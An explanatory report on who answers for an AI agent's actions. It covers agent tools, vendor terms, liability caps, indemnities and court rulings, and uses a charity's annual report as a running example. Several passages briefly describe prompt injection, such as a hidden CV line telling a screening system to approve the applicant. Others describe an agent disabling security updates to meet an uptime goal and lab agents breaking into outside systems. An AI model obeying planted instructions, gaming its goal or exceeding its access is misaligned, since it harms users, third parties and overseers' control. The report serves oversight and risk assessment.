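# Who answers for what an AI agent does, and what to check before its work is released

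## What an AI agent does for its user, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to finish a task set by a person. The tools let it open files, search the web, fill in forms, send email or run programs. An agent with access to the user's mail account can draft a letter and send it in the same run, whereas a chatbot leaves the user to decide whether to send the draft.

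Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. According to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, they commonly describe a system that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user defines.

### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes an AI agent, at its simplest, as a language model that uses tools in a loop. The user types a task, and the model responds with text that may include a request, in a fixed format, to open a file or run a search. The model can't carry out the request itself, so a program around it, which engineers call a harness, does this and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then uses that result to produce its next request.

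Suppose the task is to put this year's average rent into a leaflet. The agent lists the files in the folder, opens the leaflet, opens the spreadsheet that holds the new figure, writes the figure into the leaflet, and reopens the leaflet to check that the change was saved. The loop stops when the model writes a closing message without requesting another action, or when the loop reaches a limit set by the builder, such as a maximum number of rounds.

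Nobody writes that list of steps beforehand. The Anthropic engineers reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process, and they call a system that follows a fixed path through code a workflow. Agents are therefore useful for tasks whose steps the user cannot foresee, but forty steps in, an agent may no longer be following the plan the user approved at the start.

Seeing the result of each step helps an agent catch some of its own mistakes. If a program fails to run, the model gets an error message and can try again. This doesn't help with mistakes that produce no error. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure early on. The agent then orders too much or too little stock in later steps, and each order looks sensible given the figure.

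### Tools that read and tools that change things

The damage an agent's mistake can do depends mostly on its tools. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, Anthropic's help page for an agent product that works on a user's files and apps, divides them into read tools and write tools. Read tools let the agent look at things such as an inbox, a spreadsheet or a screenshot. Write tools let it make changes, such as deleting a file, running a command or creating a calendar invitation.

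Reading a file does not change it, but the agent may later repeat what it read. For example, an agent that has opened a list of tenants in arrears can put a tenant's name into a public document.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has a finer set of labels. A tool's maker can mark whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy or only add, whether an agent can safely repeat the same call, and whether the tool reaches people or systems outside a closed environment. If the maker leaves the labels off, the default for each is the worst case. The labels are only hints. A maker can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the protocol's maintainers require programs to treat labels as untrustworthy unless they come from a trusted source.

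Some agents work a computer through its screen, by moving the pointer and typing. Read and write labels help little there, since such an agent can do whatever a person could do at the same keyboard. For all kinds of agent, the privileges that an organisation grants determine the risk, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. One of their examples of excessive privilege is a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never granting broad access, though many organisations already go well beyond those limits.

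### What can be undone

Irreversible changes deserve the most care. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletion, sent communications and payments. A change can also be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, as a sale or a contract does.

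How easily an agent's mistake can be undone depends partly on what backups exist and how soon someone notices. If an agent overwrites a spreadsheet, someone can easily restore it from a copy of the folder made that morning, but if no copy exists, the old version is permanently lost. A wrong figure in an internal file is easy to correct the same day and much harder to correct after colleagues have copied it into their own work.

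Dayos, a business-software company whose case IMDA describes, built its rules for internal IT requests around this idea. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Password resets need no engineer, only regular audits afterwards. When a connection between two systems fails, the agent may find the cause and propose a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not handle security changes at all.

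### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When something goes wrong, people talk about responsibility, accountability and liability, which they use interchangeably in everyday speech. Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is done properly. Accountability means having to explain what happened and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty.

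Suppose a café sells packed sandwiches, and the assistant who makes them is responsible for listing sesame on the label. The assistant forgets, and a customer has an allergic reaction. The manager is accountable, which means explaining to the owners and a food inspector how the sandwich went out without a warning, and the manager may lose the job over it. The company that owns the café is liable, which means it may have to compensate the customer or pay a fine. If instead the assistant typed the warning correctly but the label printer dropped the last line, the assistant has met that responsibility, the manager is still accountable, and the company may want to recover its losses from the firm that made the printer.

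The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the intergovernmental organisation's principles for AI, notes that the meanings of terms such as "responsibility" and "accountability" vary between cultures and languages. The OECD also uses "responsibility" to mean a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and its idea of accountability includes acting to get a better outcome next time.

An agent's user is the person who gives it the task. The deployer is the organisation under whose authority the user works with the agent, often the user's employer. The vendor is the company that supplies the agent product, whether or not it also built the language model inside. Real supply chains involve more parties. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, separates model developers from the firms that provide tools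 and harnesses. It assigns developers continuing work on defences against attack, and makes deployers responsible for limiting access, watching for odd behaviour and keeping logs. One organisation can also hold several roles, for instance when it builds an agent for its own staff.

IMDA says that deploying organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, while Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for every action. Neither statement settles who is liable, because government guidance and a vendor's help page are not statutes, and a stranger harmed by an agent has agreed to neither.

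### A charity's annual report

This report uses one invented example for every check. An analyst at a housing charity gives an agent a folder of 412 files and asks it to update the annual report, post it on the charity's website and email it to 40 partner organisations. The analyst is the user, the charity is the deployer, and the company that sells the agent is the vendor.

The analyst expects three files to change: the text of the report, the spreadsheet behind its charts and the charity's list of publications. The agent should also create one new file, a PDF for the website. The other 409 files should stay unchanged, and some of them are sensitive, including case notes on tenants. The finished report makes 60 factual claims, including how many households the charity housed and how much it spent.

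| What the agent might do | Kind of action | Can the charity undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open last year's report | Read | Nothing to undo |
| Correct a total in the spreadsheet | Write | Yes, with a copy of the old version |
| Delete a file that looks like a duplicate | Write | Only if a copy exists |
| Post the report on the website | Write, reaching outside | In part: the page can come down, but readers may have saved it |
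| Email the report to 40 partners | Write, reaching outside | No, though a correction can follow |

Work is released, and leaves the user's control, when someone publishes it, sends it, pays for it or acts on it. In this job, that happens in the last two rows of the table.

### Four failures to catch

The report may contain false content, such as a wrong total, a source that does not exist, or a true number attached to the wrong year. Language models write false statements as fluently as correct ones, so readers cannot detect these errors from the style. If each of the report's 60 claims had a 99% chance of being right, and errors were independent, the report would have only about a 55% chance of being free of error (0.99^60). The 99% figure is illustrative, and real errors tend to cluster because one bad spreadsheet cell can make several sentences wrong.

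The agent may also make unintended changes to files. It might rename documents to make the folder tidier, or "correct" last year's report so that it agrees with the new one. This can happen without malice or a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as much as possible. It might switch off security updates because they require restarts, which would meet the goal as worded but defeat its purpose.

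An agent can also disclose confidential information. The case notes are in the same folder as the report, so a passage about a typical tenant may include details of a real one. The agent can disclose such details because it fails to recognise them as sensitive. It can also disclose them without publishing anything, for example by pasting a page of case notes into another company's translation service.

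The remaining failure is an unwanted external call. An external call is any action that reaches a person or system outside the user's workspace, such as an email, a purchase, a post or a request to another company's service. The analyst wants one post and 40 emails. Emailing a forty-first address from an old mailing list or buying a stock photograph for the cover would be an unwanted call. If the extra email had case notes attached, it would also be a disclosure, which is one reason to run separate checks even where they overlap.

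IMDA also lists biased or unfair actions among the harms. These are a serious concern when an agent screens job applicants or chooses suppliers. Preparing the charity's annual report involves no such decisions, so bias would show up mainly as slanted content.

Any of these failures can happen by accident, but an outsider can also cause them on purpose. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in a web page, email or file to make an agent follow their instructions instead of the user's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens it to phishing, with the model as the target. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's system to approve it. David C doubts such attacks can ever be completely prevented, because a language model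 has no built-in division between instructions and data.

### The order of the checks

The checks follow the order of the work. Before the agent starts, the analyst makes a baseline, a record of the files and data for later comparison. While the agent runs, permission prompts let the user approve single actions before the agent takes them. The post and the emails should require this approval, and the user should not give it until the other checks are finished.

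Once the agent has stopped, the analyst compares the folder with the baseline to see which files need reading. The analyst then checks the accuracy of each claim. The search for confidential information comes after any corrections, because a correction can add text that an earlier search would have missed. Next, the analyst checks that the external calls used the right web page, the right 40 addresses and the right attachment. The last step is sign-off, a named person's recorded decision that the work may go out. It covers only the version that person saw, so if a figure changes afterwards, the report goes back to the accuracy check.

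## What vendors' terms say about the user's responsibility

Vendors deal with responsibility in their own terms, and they mostly give the same answer: the user answers for what the agent does. On its help page for Claude Cowork, Anthropic holds users responsible for "all actions taken by Claude performed on your behalf". Its list of what this includes runs as follows:

- content published and messages sent
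- purchases and other financial transactions
- data that the agent reads or changes
- whatever scheduled tasks do
- whatever the agent does through the user's screen
- respect for other websites' terms, including any limits on automated access

For the charity's analyst, this covers the web post, the 40 emails and any email beyond those 40. It also covers case notes that the agent opened but didn't change, because reading counts as well as editing.

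The user answers for every action the agent takes, but some of this work is hard to supervise. A scheduled task can run while the user's computer is switched off. When an agent works through the screen, it skips the permission checks on its other tools, and Cowork's safeguard against permanent deletion does not apply. Anthropic tells users that they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead watch for odd patterns, such as the agent opening files nobody mentioned.

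A help page is only guidance. The contract for people on individual plans is Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which also governs Cowork on those plans, according to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*. It defines "Actions" as things the service does on a user's behalf, such as operating software or processing data, and the user accepts responsibility for all of them. Users also agree that actions may not work as they intended, and that they should not rely on one without independently confirming its accuracy. The analyst can confirm a spreadsheet total after the agent produces it, but confirming an email after 40 partners have received it achieves much less, so the duty to confirm an irreversible action only makes sense as a duty to check it beforehand.

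The words "on your behalf" can be read two ways when an attacker redirects the agent. Suppose an instruction planted on a web page makes the agent forward case notes to a stranger. The analyst could argue that the agent was then acting for the attacker, and Anthropic could reply that the analyst had set the task and granted the access.

### How other vendors word it

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026, version of 13 November) make users responsible for the actions its agentic features take and the content they share. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the user has to take the error up with the bank or payment provider. Enabling an outside app counts as an instruction to send it data, and OpenAI accepts no responsibility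 for the data once another company's app has it. If the analyst's agent pasted case notes into a translation app, the analyst would have authorised the transfer by switching the app on.

The *Terms of Service* for Cursor, an agent for writing software made by Anysphere, require users to evaluate any code or other output from the tool themselves, "bearing all risks associated with" its use. Anysphere added the warning about risks in June 2025, according to Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, but the published terms still name Anysphere as the other party to the contract.

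Another clause covers a feature that runs the agent's code without human review. A user who turns it on assumes all the risks, including outages, lost data and security holes, and is "solely responsible for any impact resulting from use of this feature". Anysphere adds that the user must arrange safeguards, testing and monitoring. The contract therefore places much the same risk on a user who reviews every suggestion as on one who reviews none, although only the reviewer had a chance to stop the error.

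SpaceXSI, an affiliate of Anysphere, goes further in its *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the Grok chatbot. The terms list "Agentic Actions" such as sending communications, modifying files and dealing with financial institutions. The user accepts any resulting costs or liabilities, and SpaceXSI disclaims all liability for such actions as far as the law allows.

Google's and Microsoft's terms for their consumer products are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of six services, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, as they stood in November 2025. Pairs of annotators answered 59 questions about each service's documents. They found that none of the six services assured accuracy, performance or stability, and that all six disclaimed warranties, for both paying and free users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude,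 2026) reports that users of GitHub's coding assistant, also called Copilot, bear full responsibility for its suggestions and must make sure that none breaks the law or infringes anyone's intellectual property or privacy.

Reviewing the work may not improve the user's position. The *Master Services Agreement* of Cognition, another agent vendor, requires the customer to judge whether output suits its purpose. Cognition disclaims liability for the consequences if the customer fails to review the output or if the customer accepts it.

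One argument for putting this much responsibility on users is that they pick the task, grant the access and decide whether to approve each step, while the vendor cannot know whether the charity housed 312 households or 321. OpenAI gives roughly this reason, writing that users decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets. But users cannot make the model less likely to err, and Pandit and colleagues object that the terms hold users responsible for its output without giving them any information about how it works or any control over it.

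### Who owns the output and who checks it

Users do get ownership of the output. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individuals outside Europe, OpenAI gives users all its rights in the output, "if any". Anthropic and Anysphere use nearly the same wording. A vendor can transfer only the rights it has, so the transfer does not guarantee that copyright protects the text or that nobody else has a claim to part of it. Another user may receive similar output and have just as good a right to it.

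Users who own the output also have a duty to check it. OpenAI requires them to evaluate output for accuracy and suitability before they use or share it, with human review "as appropriate". It also forbids them to use output about a person for decisions that could affect that person legally or materially, such as decisions about housing. The analyst may use an agent to update the annual report, but would probably break the contract by asking it which applicants should get a flat.

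All these vendors supply their individual plans "as is". In a contract, this means the vendor does not promise that the product is accurate, suits the buyer's purpose or works without errors.

### What a cap leaves of a $50,000 loss

A liability cap is the most that one party to a contract will pay the other, however large the loss. OpenAI sets its cap at $100 or the fees the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic and Anysphere count only six months of fees, with the same $100 minimum.

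Suppose an agent's mistake costs a user $50,000, and the user has paid $20 a month for the past year. OpenAI would owe at most the $240 paid over those 12 months, and the user would bear at least $49,760. With a six-month cap, the user could recover at most $120, and on a free plan, $100. A 12-month cap would cover the full loss only if the user paid about $4,170 a month.

Those figures are maximums, and the user may get nothing. The user first has to show that the vendor is liable, and the vendors' terms exclude some kinds of loss entirely. OpenAI will not pay for indirect losses, or for lost profits, goodwill or data. If a funder withdrew a $50,000 grant over a wrong figure in the report, OpenAI could argue that it owed nothing. Anthropic excludes direct losses too, so on a literal reading of its terms it would owe nothing, whatever the cap.

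Pursuing the money also takes effort. OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Users can still go to small claims court. Few people would sue Anysphere for $120, since its terms require them to do so in one of two Texas counties, within one year for federal claims and two years for state claims.

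### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's costs when an outsider makes a claim. Suppose a tenant finds private details in the published report and sues the vendor, which spends $20,000 on lawyers and settles for $30,000. If the user has indemnified the vendor, the vendor can ask the user for the whole $50,000. The cap doesn't protect the user, because in these contracts for individuals it limits only what the vendor pays.

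Vendors differ more on indemnities than on anything else. Anthropic asks individuals to cover claims related to their use of its services, including the agent's actions. Anysphere asks its users to cover only claims that arise from misuse, from a breach of the terms or the law, or from material they put into the tool. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and other organisations.

| Contract for individuals | Cap on what the vendor pays | Most a user could recover after a year at $20 a month | Who indemnifies whom |
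|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | The user indemnifies Anthropic |
| OpenAI, outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | Organisations indemnify OpenAI; private individuals do not |
| Anysphere | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $120 | The user indemnifies Anysphere for misuse, breaches and the user's own material |
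| SpaceXSI | Fees paid or $100, whichever is greater | $240 | The user indemnifies SpaceXSI |

Responsibility is less clear when an analyst does the charity's work on a personal account. OpenAI requires anyone who uses its services for an organisation to have authority to accept the terms on its behalf. An analyst who has that authority may have committed the charity to an indemnity that its managers have never read, while one who lacks it has been in breach of the terms from the start.

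### What organisations get for their money

Business contracts give the customer more protection. In its *Master Services Agreement*, Anysphere promises that the service will perform substantially as its documentation describes. It also indemnifies the customer against third-party claims that the tool's suggestions infringe intellectual property. Each side's liability is capped at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the indemnities. A company that pays $40 a month for each of 50 staff spends $24,000 a year, so it could recover up to 48% of a $50,000 loss if the contract allows recovery for that kind of loss.

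Other parts of the terms hardly change. The clause on automatic execution is the same, and the customer is responsible for how its staff use the tool, so a business plan puts the contractual burden on the charity rather than the analyst. Anysphere also leaves backups to the customer and accepts no liability for lost or altered data, which alone is a good reason to make a baseline before the agent starts.

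OpenAI likewise indemnifies some paying customers against claims that output infringes intellectual property. The indemnity covers organisations that build on its models through its programming interface, and those with ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare. The clause does not mention ChatGPT Business, and beta features are not covered. Customers lose the protection if they ignored OpenAI's safety features, or if they knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe.

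Customers also lose the indemnity if someone "modified" or "transformed" the output, which is hard to reconcile with their duty to check it. Read literally, the clause would withdraw the indemnity from a customer who corrected a mistake in the output but keep it for one who published the output unchanged. Anysphere avoids this problem by excluding modifications only where the alleged infringement relates to the change.

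Both indemnities cover intellectual property and little else. They might help the charity if its agent had closely copied a passage from another organisation's report. They would not cover a wrong total, an overwritten file or case notes sent to the wrong partner.

### Terms written for assistants

To see how common these arrangements are, Treude gathered 14 public documents that govern nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. They include terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub, Google and Anysphere. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, data handling, and how the documents describe use and delegation. They discussed ambiguous cases until they agreed.

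The researchers found that the terms of all nine tools give users rights in the output and make them responsible for its correctness and legality. The vendors differed in how much they asked users to indemnify and in how they used users' data. Replit, for example, may train models on material that users publish in public apps. Treude also notes that the duties to verify output and check licences rarely appear in the products themselves. Developers may see them only when they open an account, in legal language that few are trained to read.

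Treude's main argument is about delegation. The documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, so delegating a job counts as using a tool. He thinks this made sense when a coding assistant was a sophisticated autocomplete, because the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and could fairly be said to have chosen the result. But an agent may plan a job and change 30 files before anyone looks, so the person who typed the request has chosen very little of what happened.

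Treude suggests tying responsibility to events such as starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change, and merging or deploying it. In the charity's case, the analyst would answer for the request, and whoever approved the emails would answer for the approval. This is harder to apply to a step nobody approved, such as the agent renaming a file unprompted, and Treude does not propose who should bear the consequences. He presents the work as a research agenda with preliminary findings. Public documents also cannot show what large customers negotiate in private.

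Some vendors' current terms deal with agents more directly. Treude read the January 2026 version of OpenAI's service terms. The November version has a section on agents, and SpaceXSI's October terms define agentic actions at length, so it is no longer fair to say that vendors write only with assistants in mind. But Treude's complaint about delegation still holds, because both companies make the user responsible for an agent's actions without distinguishing those the user approved from those the user never saw.

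### People outside the contract

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. The tenant whose details appear in the annual report never agreed to any terms, so the vendor's liability cap does not limit the tenant's claim, and the tenant can sue whomever the law allows. The tenant cannot rely on the contract either. Anysphere's business agreement gives no rights to outsiders other than its own affiliates.

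Courts and statutes determine whether the tenant has a claim. The contract between the vendor and the charity then affects which of them bears the cost. If the tenant wins $50,000 from the charity, the vendor's liability cap limits how much the charity can recover from the vendor. If the tenant wins it from the vendor, an indemnity may let the vendor reclaim the money from the charity, provided the charity can pay.

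Consumer law can also override what the parties agreed, and the vendors acknowledge this by limiting their disclaimers to what the law permits. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* promise reasonable skill and care to consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. They make the company responsible for losses that its breach caused or that it could reasonably have foreseen, allow users to go to their local courts, and omit the $100 cap. SpaceXSI has nearly the same liability rule for European consumers.

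Pandit and colleagues argue that even the terms offered to Europeans may be unfair under EU consumer law because they are one-sided and hard to understand. This is the researchers' assessment, not a court's.

These protections depend on why someone uses the product. In an addendum for commercial and business use, OpenAI restores the cap on its liability, the exclusion of indirect losses and Californian law, and again requires organisations to indemnify it. Someone in Dublin who plans a holiday with ChatGPT therefore has rights that an analyst using the same kind of account to prepare a charity's annual report probably lacks.

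## What courts and laws say about who answers

A tenant whose details appear in the charity's annual report cannot sue the AI agent that put them there, because only a legal person can owe money or defend a claim in court. A legal person is a human being or an organisation that the law treats similarly, such as a company or a charity. An AI agent is neither, and it has no money or insurance to pay with. A court therefore has to connect the agent's act to a person or organisation, which lawyers call attribution.

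### Four ways to attribute an agent's acts

In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else, called the principal. If a charity's buyer orders 500 chairs with the charity's authority, the charity must pay for them. An AI agent cannot agree to anything, so it is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

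For contracts, the result is much the same. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two programs can make a contract that binds the people using them, even if nobody reviewed what the programs did. If the analyst's agent bought a stock photograph for the report's cover, the charity would probably have to pay for it. The Act lets individuals cancel some orders they place by mistake with a seller's program, such as by typing 100 instead of 10, but it doesn't cover mistakes made by their own software.

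Agency law can still apply to a vendor, because a vendor is a legal person. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software claimed that its screening discriminated against him. A federal judge in California let the claim go ahead in July 2024, on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. Her ruling did not decide whether the screening was discriminatory.

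Employers also answer for harm their staff carelessly cause while doing their jobs, even if the managers did nothing wrong. The charity would therefore be liable if the analyst carelessly published case notes. The tenant could sue the analyst too, but the charity is more likely to have money or insurance. California requires employers to cover losses that staff incur in doing their work, and German labour courts do not make employees pay their employer for slight carelessness.

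This rule applies to human staff, which leaves a gap when an AI agent does the work. If a temp carelessly emails case notes to a stranger, the tenant only has to show that the temp was careless. If an AI agent sends the same email, the tenant has to find a person who was careless, and that person may not exist. It might be the analyst who gave the agent access to the notes or the manager who set no rules.

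Finding that person is the business of negligence law. The tenant must show that someone owed the tenant a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping a precaution is careless if its burden B is less than the probability P of harm multiplied by the size of the loss L:

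B < P × L

Suppose searching the finished report for tenants' names would cost $40 of the analyst's time. If there is a 2% chance that the report contains one, and the resulting loss would be $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000 and skipping the search is careless. If the chance were only 0.05%, the expected loss would be $25 and the charity could defend skipping the search. Courts seldom have such figures, but the comparison shows why the same check can be legally necessary for one job and optional for another. The vendor's terms may also count against the charity, because the tenant could point out that they included an instruction to check everything, so the charity knew about the risk.

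Under product liability, the maker of a defective product answers for the harm it causes, and the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. American courts developed these rules for physical goods and disagree about whether they cover software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to go ahead with product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the charity recover a lost grant.

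### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most direct American ruling on who acts when an AI agent acts came from a dispute about shopping on Amazon.com. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products there through the user's own account. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the store. Perplexity declined to add the label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

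Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, that it obtained information by doing so, and that this cost Amazon at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, barring the Assistant from customers' accounts. The customers had given the Assistant permission but Amazon had not, and she thought Amazon was likely to win for that reason. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold within days, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for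 Now* (2026) reported. Three Ninth Circuit judges overturned it on 4 August. Commentary written before then treats the injunction as good law, so it is out of date.

Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts from the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant, "however advanced", is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

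The court chose the user, rather than Perplexity, as the one using the tool because of how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer then makes the requests to Amazon. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The tool argument alone would not have been enough, because the statute counts companies as persons and Perplexity could therefore have been the one using the tool.

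That also separated the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Amazon relied on. There, the Ninth Circuit held a company liable when its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In a later dispute, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a court found no access by a company whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that with both, the user's own machine contacts the website.

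The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA might make criminals of people who only shopped with an AI browser. The CFAA is a criminal statute as well as a ground for lawsuits, and under the principle of lenity, courts settle real doubt about a criminal law in favour of the accused. The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not pick the best price.

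### What the ruling leaves open

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, including in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence and other civil wrongs. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court also did not decide whether the access was authorised. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, because the appeal concerned a temporary order.

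The result might be different for an agent that runs on its vendor's servers. Because such an agent contacts websites directly, both law firms think a court could find that the vendor accessed them. Many agents can work this way. For example, a scheduled task that runs while the user's computer is off can't be using that computer's browser. Who answers for a website visit could therefore depend on where the agent runs, even when two agents look the same to the analyst.

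The ruling creates a risk for users. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He notes that people would risk lawsuits for ordinary browsing if every website's terms were enforceable, but he also finds it hard to say why the law should ignore Amazon's wishes when the company had made them plain.

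Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. LinkedIn lost its CFAA argument against hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from its site. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray. If the charity's agent logged in to a partner's website whose terms forbid automated access, the partner could make a similar claim against the charity. The partner would have to show a loss, though, and a single login to download a form would hardly justify a lawsuit.

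On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how the Assistant works, because the August ruling rests on the court's understanding of that.

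Amazon also began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The notice cites the customer's contract, although Amazon's complaint is about Meta's product.

All of this concerns agents that do what their users ask. In the summer of 2026, AI laboratories' own agents broke into outside systems. It is unclear how laws that require intent apply to such cases, because a company may intend the task it sets without intending the break-in.

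### Organisations that blamed the software

Organisations have had little success arguing that their software is responsible for its own actions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site stated the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

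In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

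Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have read the correct page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was right and another wrong. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was very small, but the reasoning fits the charity well. A partner who relies on a wrong figure in the annual report has no reason to suspect that figure more than the others.

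In June 2026, a German court rejected a similar argument in a case about the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. It did not accept the defence that users can check the summaries themselves. People read a summary to avoid reading the sources, and they lose that benefit if they have to check the summary against them.

An American court gave more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT's output could be wrong. The journalist had seen the warnings and doubted the claim, and he soon established that it was false and never published it.

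If the user had published the output, Walters would have had a much better claim against him and his publication. The warning protected OpenAI because the only reader was a user who knew the output could be wrong. The charity's readers would get a report with the charity's name on the cover, so the charity could not count on the same defence. Similarly, when lawyers file invented citations, courts penalise the person who signed the document.

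### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the argument that the tribunal found remarkable. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose the agent renames a folder of case notes without being asked, and the charity's website software then publishes it. Under California's AB 316, the charity could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. AB 316 still allows it to argue that nobody could have foreseen the leak, that something else caused it, or that another party was partly at fault. The tenant would also still have to prove negligence or some other ground for the claim, because AB 316 creates no new liability. Nor does it determine whether the charity or the vendor is responsible. Both could be defendants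 in the same case, each arguing that the other should have prevented the leak.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

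It is hard for an outsider to prove a defect in an AI system, so the Directive makes this easier. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The vendor remains responsible for defects caused by later updates under its control. An update that changes an older product substantially can bring it under the new rules.

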